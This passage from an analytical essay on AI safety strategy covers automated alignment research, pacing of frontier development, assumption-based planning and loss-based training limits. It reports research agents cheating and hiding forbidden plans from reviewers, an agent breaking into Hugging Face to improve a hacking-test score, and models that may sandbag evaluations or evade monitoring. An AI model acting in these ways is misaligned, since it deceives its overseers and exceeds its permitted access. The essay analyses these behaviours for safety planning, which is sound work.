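A method that raised a model's score from 40% to 70% had closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so neglecting any benchmark lowered it sharply. For example, closing 50% of the gap on two benchmarks and 4% on a third gives 22%, compared with an ordinary average of 35%.

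The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in AI safety, for ideas on seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human ideas.

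Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI's score was the best of about 150 attempts, which favours lucky results. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so a developer can afford many attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help them.

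Another of their experiments comes closer to bootstrapping. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than itself. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. The result is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet was working directly to raise the audit score.

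The agents could reduce these failures so quickly because somebody had already worked out how to measure them. Much safety research consists of deciding what to study. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI can do that well. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

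The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would do so 77% of the time. Coin flips on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

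A model that disagrees with experts may still be right. The researchers' own agreement was only about 53% before discussion, and a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks for disagreeing with them. But there is no evidence that the models' choices were better, and a developer can't hand over research decisions on the hope that they were. Baig and colleagues also found that Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different questions, so part of the weakness may be easy to fix.

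The two studies suggest that AI will speed up safety research unevenly. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train. But some serious failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days, and each test of a fix would then also take days.

Suppose that, without AI's help, it takes a year of safety research to make a year's worth of capability gains safe. If AI then makes capability research six times as fast and safety research three times as fast, one calendar year brings six years' worth of capability gains but only three years' worth of safety work. The developer would have to stop improving capabilities for another year to let safety research catch up, unless it had given safety research more people and chips from the start.

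AI agents doing research also can't always be trusted. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods their agents proposed. Most of these agents reran the same method to get a lucky score, but a few tried to hide from the reviewer that their plan was forbidden. None of the cheating produced a winning method, but these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. An AI that was trying hard could do much more damage in research where no benchmark would expose it.

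### Will a company stop?

If safety research falls behind, the plan depends on developers slowing down. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes three things that safe development requires: safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. A company with excellent researchers and accurate tests could still cause a disaster by continuing development after bad test results.

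Shah and colleagues want developers to make a safety case for each system. Developers can argue that current models couldn't cause severe harm even if they tried, but Shah and colleagues think this argument may soon stop applying. Developers would then have to show that they would catch any harmful action in time, that training had given the model the right goals, or that they understood the model well enough to certify it. The paper's authors consider that level of understanding a long way off and see serious gaps in the argument about training. Companies may therefore soon have to choose between stopping and going ahead without a convincing case.

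In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model from that month to January. Nothing had gone wrong to force the decision, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explained that the company's security and alignment didn't yet meet the standard it wanted for the next generation. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance the frontier to projects such as alignment.

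Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable AI. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Members of the AI Futures Project have estimated how much time such measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) covers Anthropic's proposals, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) covers a limit on the computation that companies spend on capability research.

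| Measure | Event | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI research fully automated | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Nearly all white-collar work automated | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | AI research fully automated | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Nearly all white-collar work automated | 3.5–5 months |
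| 15% cap on computation for capability research, from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About 1 year |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide ranges, and he thinks the first is slightly too low. The six weeks make so little difference because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, and a run that starts in January can use whatever the researchers discover in the meantime. Olle Häggström was also unimpressed by the 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the most dangerous AI, in which case the waits would total at most 12 weeks.

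These estimates leave out some of what the delay was for. A hundred people working on alignment for six weeks do almost 12 person-years of work, and better security is useful however soon the next model arrives. The delay also shows that a leading company will accept some commercial cost before anything has gone wrong, though not that it would stop for a year. Amodei still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

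OpenAI has paused training too, but only after an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. The agent was trying to improve its score on a hacking test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). After earlier changes of pace at Anthropic, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

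Westover doubts that a rule about safety cases would provide it. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Without an agreed standard, auditors would have to make contestable judgements while the company lost money every day. A company could keep a promise to stop if its safety case failed and still never stop, because nobody would establish that the case had failed.

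He also objects that stopping at the last moment is like driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. Like Christiano, he worries that someone could steal the methods behind the model. Westover would rather limit research now, for example by keeping AI models out of AI research until they are six months old. A fixed delay would be much easier to check than a safety case, but it would apply equally to harmless and dangerous models, so it would hold back a lot of research unnecessarily if the danger turned out to be further away.

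### Plans that don't rely on a company stopping

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* rests on the opposite expectation, that the winner of the race won't have much of a lead or slow down alone. It recommends an international deal, called Plan A. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and they advance together slowly enough to delay superintelligence until 2040. To deter cheating, each country can destroy the other's computing capacity if it is willing to lose its own.

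This replaces one demanding premise with several others:

- **Governments can find the chips.** The scenario's authors think they could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips through data centres and sales records, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The rest could still matter. If the world had the equivalent of 100 million of Nvidia's H100s, 1.5% would be 1.5 million, over 90 times as many chips as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.
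- **Governments can agree on what to allow.** The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan has plenty of detail on watching each other's computers but almost none on how countries would decide which uses to permit.
- **The deal comes in time.** The scenario puts it in 2029. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that AI able to replace the best AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. On that forecast, a deal in 2029 would be too late.

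The last problem explains why Lifland wants to pause research as soon as possible and negotiate during the pause. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead. If talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter deal, often called Plan S, under which nobody would develop superintelligence until it was safe to do so. The deal would depend less on solving alignment while AI advances, but might have to last for decades.

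If companies won't stop by themselves and governments can't agree, Google DeepMind's plan provides no good way to handle capabilities advancing faster than safety work. A domestic law might help. Amodei now wants governments to be able to block the training or internal use of an unacceptably risky model. Lifland sees many problems with this, but prefers it to trusting a company to weigh the risks of its own work.

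### Which safeguards competitors will copy

Shah and colleagues warn that restraint by some developers may not accomplish much if an incautious one races ahead. They hope for a broad consensus on standards, but without laws to enforce it, it will only hold for measures that companies can afford.

Amodei thinks competition can spread good practices. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top, and thinks it works best for the leading company. That gives a company that wants to spread good practices a reason to stay in the lead, but doing so also speeds up the race. Amodei (2026) had warned in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that commercial pressure could also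 start a race to the bottom.

A simple example shows when each kind of race is likely. Suppose five companies can each adopt a measure that lowers a risk they all share, and each adoption is worth 1 point to every company. A company that adopts the measure alone also gains 2.5 points from recruits and customers who value it, so it will adopt the measure if it costs less than 3.5 points. If all five adopt it, none gains this advantage, but each gains 5 points from the lower risk. A measure that costs 4 points would therefore leave every company better off if they all adopted it, yet none would adopt it alone.

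Giving outside evaluators the same access as employees seems to require little sacrifice from a developer. Anthropic committed to this on its own in September 2026, and the White House and the industry soon advocated similar steps in an accord. A long pause would require far more sacrifice. Anthropic has said that the leading laboratories would have to take part and would need a credible way to show they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in the same article, didn't believe the call to slow down was genuine.

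Technical fixes fall somewhere in between, and the harm they do to a model's abilities is easy to miss. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's general abilities, but their tests were too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods made the models worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but it is hard to dismiss all ten that way. Customers would notice if a model ignored their instructions more often, and a competitor could win them over by leaving out the fix.

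Shah and colleagues respond to such trade-offs by studying "safer design patterns", aiming to measure how much performance is lost by adding a safety property and then reduce that loss. In the example above, all five companies would adopt the measure without a law if its performance loss fell from 4 points to 3, but none would be persuaded if it became 20% more effective and the loss stayed at 4. A company that wants its safety research to protect people from its competitors' models should therefore often work on reducing the performance loss first.

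## How can a plan notice and survive a failed assumption?

Google DeepMind's plan depends on five listed assumptions and at least four unlisted ones, so there is a good chance that at least one is wrong. Military planners have the same problem. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method called assumption-based planning for the US Army, which had been extrapolating current trends. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) argue in *Assumption-Based Planning* that planning for the most likely future is reasonable in a stable world but risky in an uncertain one. In their method, planners start from an existing plan, list its assumptions about the future, and identify which ones could fail.

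### How assumption-based planning works

Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, explains the method with a plan for a romantic dinner on a restaurant's patio. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan's success depends heavily on it, and vulnerable if future events could overturn it. The assumption that the guest will be available is load-bearing for any dinner for two. It is very vulnerable on a first date, but fairly safe for a spouse's birthday dinner. Assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable cause the worst surprises.

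Planners prepare for such surprises in three ways. They look for signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption is failing or becoming more vulnerable, such as a forecast of rain on the morning of the dinner. They take shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold, such as repairing an unreliable car. They also take hedging actions, which prepare for an assumption's failure, such as arranging to borrow a neighbour's car in case their own breaks down.

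An AI developer can also make some of its assumptions more likely to hold. It can make progress more gradual by increasing training computation in several small steps instead of one large one, and it can help keep models' reasoning readable by avoiding designs that reason in numbers rather than words. But nobody can control whether AI capability stops at the human level.

Planners who notice a vulnerable assumption also need to prepare for its failure. Dewar recalls a manufacturer whose plans assumed that the economy would keep booming. When the RAND team pointed this out in late 2000, the head of planning was taken aback, but agreed that the company should think through a downturn. The market fell before the company had finished doing so, and although the fall wasn't a complete surprise, the company wasn't fully ready for it.

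Dewar and colleagues want signposts to be unambiguous and hard to fake. In one of their scenarios, the United Nations replaces the United States as the world's policeman. One UN intervention, or even three in the next four conflicts, would be weak evidence of this, so the planners would have to judge how many were enough.

The oil company Shell found a better signpost in the 1980s. It was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic, which would be a bad investment if relations with the Soviet Union improved and Europe opened its market to cheap Soviet gas. Shell's planners identified people who might lead a reform of the Soviet economy, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. The appointment was public and hard to misread, and it came years before the gas market changed.

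### Signposts for the five assumptions

The table applies the method to Shah and colleagues' assumptions. The first assumption has two rows because it can fail in two ways. The assumptions about timelines and acceleration are mostly claims that something could happen, so their signposts show when the uncertainty is ending. An asterisk marks a new application of the method. The other entries restate published proposals, mostly Shah and colleagues' own.

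| Assumption | Signpost | Hedge | Change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current paradigm: scaling keeps working | Two large increases in training computation in a row bring less than half the forecast gain* | Keep monitoring and access limits on existing models* | Move effort from preparing for the next model to foundational research* |
| Current paradigm: no other method replaces it | A system trained in a very different way matches the best models on a broad capability index* | Fund agent foundations, the science of deep learning and formal methods | Keep capability tests and sandboxes; redesign methods that shape motives or read reasoning* |
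| No human ceiling | For three model generations, scores stay near those of the best experts on tasks with clear room for improvement* | Keep training expert reviewers* | Let experts settle the hard cases, with AI sorting the rest* |
| Uncertain timelines | Forecasts from several independent methods fall within the same two years* | "Anytime" measures that are ready at short notice | If the date is near, put security first; if it is far away, do more slow research* |
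| Potential for accelerating improvement | Capability grows at twice its fastest earlier sustained rate, and extra computation doesn't explain it | Use AI to speed up safety research | Schedule safety reviews by research input instead of by date |
| Approximate continuity | A model beats written forecasts for several unrelated skills by more than the safety margin* | Wide safety margins | Take the model out of use, return to the previous one and retest* |

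The signpost for acceleration is close to Anthropic's threshold, and the change of plan beside it follows from Albanie's remarks to Filan about shortening the interval between checks. Choosing the numbers in the new entries before the results arrive matters more than their exact values, because a developer that waits can nearly always find a reason to discount a disappointing training run or a surprising model.

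Dewar and colleagues also want planners to decide who will watch each signpost, and this need not be the organisation that made the plan. Only the developer can compare a new model with its internal forecasts, but outsiders are probably better placed to judge whether a rival method is catching up, because the developer has a lot of money invested in the current method.

### Failures that come together

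One event can undermine several assumptions. Dewar and colleagues point out that in 1985, signs that the Soviet Union was about to break up would have affected American assumptions about nuclear deterrence, military bases, containment and the future of NATO.

A change of paradigm could do the same to an AI safety plan. The first large system built with a new method might be far more capable than earlier models suggested, in which case the assumption of gradual progress would fail too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paradigm change and a large jump in capability each have a 10% chance of happening in the next three years. If they were independent, the chance of both would be 1%. If a paradigm change made a jump 50% likely, the chance of both would be 5%. A developer that treated the two risks as independent would then underestimate the chance of both by a factor of five.

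A paradigm change can also stop the signposts from working. Caputo warned in 2025 that the frontier AI laws then being prepared in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China were largely based on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the path to more capable AI. If progress came from another method, a regulator monitoring pretraining would see nothing unusual as capability rose.

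Strong acceleration would make AGI arrive sooner and leave less time for each safety review. It would also make a paradigm change more likely, since AI researchers could work through years' worth of ideas in months. A developer that sees clear signs of acceleration should therefore immediately recheck its assumptions about the paradigm, the arrival date and gradual progress.

Some failures make others less likely, at least for a while. If scaling stopped working, AGI would probably arrive later and a fast feedback loop would be harder to start. But companies would also have more reason to try new methods, which might lead to a paradigm change and then a jump in capabilities. A developer that had relaxed during the plateau would be unprepared for that jump.

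### Hedges that conflict

A plateau and a jump in capability call for different preparations. If progress stalls, a developer should hire people for long projects and let them work on theory without expecting results for years. If capability jumps, the developer has to halt work immediately, which requires staff on call, secure storage for the model, money in reserve and a practised procedure. A company can do some of both, but they compete for the same staff and money.

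Responding to a jump is more urgent than responding to a plateau. Recognising a plateau six months late wastes some research effort, but a developer that takes six months to recognise a jump may have spent that time running a system its safeguards couldn't contain. It therefore makes sense to require much more evidence before reorganising for a plateau than before halting for a few days. Even after a long plateau, a developer should keep its ability to halt, because progress can resume suddenly, as it did in OpenAI's pretraining in 2026.

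Relying on AI to help safety research keep up with accelerating progress can leave a developer less prepared for a sudden jump in capabilities. If AI does most of the safety research and the newest model suddenly looks dangerous, withdrawing it also stops much of the work needed to understand the problem. The developer would need an older, well-tested model to take over, and would have to check beforehand that it was good enough.

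A new strategy can also bring new assumptions. Dewar describes a company that responds to a cheaper competitor by rebuilding its factories in a new way. The company now depends on equipment arriving on time and on interest rates staying stable, neither of which mattered before. Limits on AI development can also make a plan depend on new assumptions.

### Pachocki's common limits

In November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss as a shared signpost. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central paragraph of the proposal. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The industry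 would then set the next limit in the same way.

He doesn't say where the first limit should be, but he expects new transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale. He also expects current methods of auditing alignment to work less well by then, and models to be more aware that they are being tested.

OpenAI's unnamed internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, the recent rate that Cotra and Denain found, it will reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the rate before February 2026, reaching 0.70 would take about 17 months. If the limit were 0.70, developers would have between about two and a half and 17 months to develop better monitoring.

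Loss is a useful signpost because it is a single number that a developer can calculate for any base model, before post-training. It also reflects better algorithms and data as well as more computation, so a developer couldn't get round the limit by training more efficiently. A model probably can't fake its loss as easily as it could fake a poor result on a capability test, since developers measure loss on the base model, before reinforcement learning has trained it to act as an agent.

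Comparing models from different companies is harder. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. One splits the passage into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.80 per token. The other splits it into 300 tokens and has a loss of 0.67 per token, so it appears to have crossed a limit of 0.70 although it predicts no better. Dividing the total loss by characters instead of tokens solves this, since both models then score 0.20.

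Several OpenAI employees replied that such adjustments were easy and that the company hadn't made a specific proposal. But a common limit would also require a common test, and each company currently measures loss on its own data. Mowshowitz thinks the measure is useful even without a common scale, because the change in loss between models from the same developer matters most at first.

### Kaplan's reply

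Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed shared measures to slow development, with the aim of avoiding "recursive self-improvement without human oversight". The curve ends with three unreleased models, from August, September and November. 机器之心 reports that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the most capable model Anthropic has released. Anyone tracking only released models would therefore see a signpost late.

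Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but gave three drawbacks of using it as a limit. The Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026) summarises them.

First, loss doesn't reflect the capability a model gains from reinforcement learning. If companies had agreed in early 2025 not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable despite its higher loss.

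The second is that companies could easily manipulate it. At almost no cost, a developer could change its training so that measured loss got worse while the model stayed just as capable. For instance, it might leave code similar to the test data out of pretraining and teach the model that kind of code later. Most benchmarks give companies a reason to make a model look better than it is, but a loss limit would give them a reason to make it look worse. Davidmanheim still thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives, except when a company deliberately sabotages its score on a known dataset.

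The third drawback is that if an agreement limited only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones helped cause some recent incidents. This drawback is the most serious for a safety plan, because a limit meant to allow time for better oversight could encourage the kind of training that most needs oversight. But slower pretraining would also help keep models' reasoning readable, because better base models need to write down less of it.

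Kaplan wants developers to track three things alongside loss: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Tracking the first would have caught o3. The second comes closest to the danger that Pachocki's milestone is supposed to address. Kaplan also thinks these measures would work well with Amodei's proposed waiting period for new models. Pachocki had already asked for "other measurements" besides loss, so the two proposals are compatible. The main difficulty is that all three are harder to measure than loss.

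Research could continue under either version of the limit. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that companies would keep accumulating better algorithms, and Lorica reports that Anthropic has the same worry. Once the industry lifted the limit, a developer could apply all of that research to a single training run. gw attributed the steep fall in OpenAI's loss to a similar backlog that had built up by accident. A limit meant to keep progress gradual could therefore cause a jump when it ended, unless developers raised it in small steps or limited research as well.

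Stein-Perlman would rather cap computation. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to specify which work such a cap should cover. They want a definition that still works if companies relabel their projects, and that reasonable experts would mostly agree on. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but it would also restrict safety research, so they exclude some activities and prefer to count too much than too little. Such a cap would cover reinforcement learning and experiments, which a loss limit leaves out. It wouldn't show how capable the resulting models were, so developers would still need other signposts.

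Deciding when to lift a loss limit would also be much harder than deciding when to apply it. A developer can see when loss reaches 0.70, but Stein-Perlman says that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to continue, and doubts that anyone will soon. If the milestone for resuming is vague, companies will be under pressure to declare that they've reached it. If it is strict, the pause may last for years, and some companies may leave the agreement.

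### Can developers trust their signposts?

Most signposts in the table depend on measuring capability, which is getting harder. Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported on 20 November that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. One difficulty is that METR has to time people on its tasks. If a task takes a month, timing five people on it takes five months of skilled work and yields one data point.

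According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. AI models did worse on tasks that required judgement than on coding. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. A signpost based only on coding and mathematics could therefore make AI look close to automating research when it still lacked an essential skill. It could also fail to show when AI acquired that skill.

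Rates of progress seem to be more reliable than levels of capability. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time for the length of tasks AI can do changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make the task lengths themselves 2.3 times too long or too short, which is about 1.2 doublings. With one doubling every four months, a developer that planned to act when AI could do 100-hour tasks might act almost five months too early or too late. The error would matter less to a developer watching for a change in the doubling time.

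Other errors tend to make AI look safer than it is. Collman and colleagues treat evaluations as a lower bound on capability because users may later get more out of a model. They add that highly capable models will probably be able to do badly on purpose, which makes the results least trustworthy after a dramatic leap, when a developer relying on continuity would need them most.

Developers can also pass a signpost without noticing. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic's models of 15 July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If progress was twice as fast as before, the 16 weeks in between were equivalent to about seven months at the old pace.

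METR's review of another part of Anthropic's August report shows how much can depend on a capability estimate. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. They based this judgment mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but did neither.

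METR's reassurance therefore lasts only while capabilities stay limited. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. Any of these could make the reassurance out of date without a visible signpost.

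Using several signposts helps, but only if they don't share the same weaknesses. Suppose an assumption has a 5% chance of having failed, and a signpost gives a warning in 80% of real failures and 10% of other cases. After one warning, the chance of a real failure is about 30%:

0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30

If a second, independent signpost of the same quality also gives a warning, the chance rises to 77%. But both will give warnings in only 64% of real failures, so a developer that waits for two warnings will miss more than a third. One warning should be enough for a minor, reversible response such as a short halt, and the developer can wait for the second before doing something more disruptive. If both signposts use the same benchmarks, the second adds much less. Two capability indices can rise together simply because developers have trained their models on the kinds of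 tasks that both contain.

Outsiders could check how a company interprets its signposts if they had the evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk about auditing safety claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI might try to escape human control. Companies report good results on alignment benchmarks, but it's hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra wants companies and independent investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions.

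This would conflict with the secrecy that companies want, as Anthropic showed when it redacted METR's study of acceleration. METR says that much of the redacted evidence could support more than one interpretation. Outside opinions would be most useful when evidence is ambiguous, because a company under commercial pressure has a reason to prefer the interpretation that lets it continue.

Some assumptions may have no reliable signpost. Dewar and colleagues discuss the anti-tank weapons that surprised armies in the 1973 Arab–Israeli war. When the first clear sign that an assumption has failed could be a surprise like that, they recommend doing some hedging immediately. A sudden jump in capability that the model conceals would be that kind of surprise, so a developer needs access limits, secure storage and a procedure for halting work in place before it trains the model.
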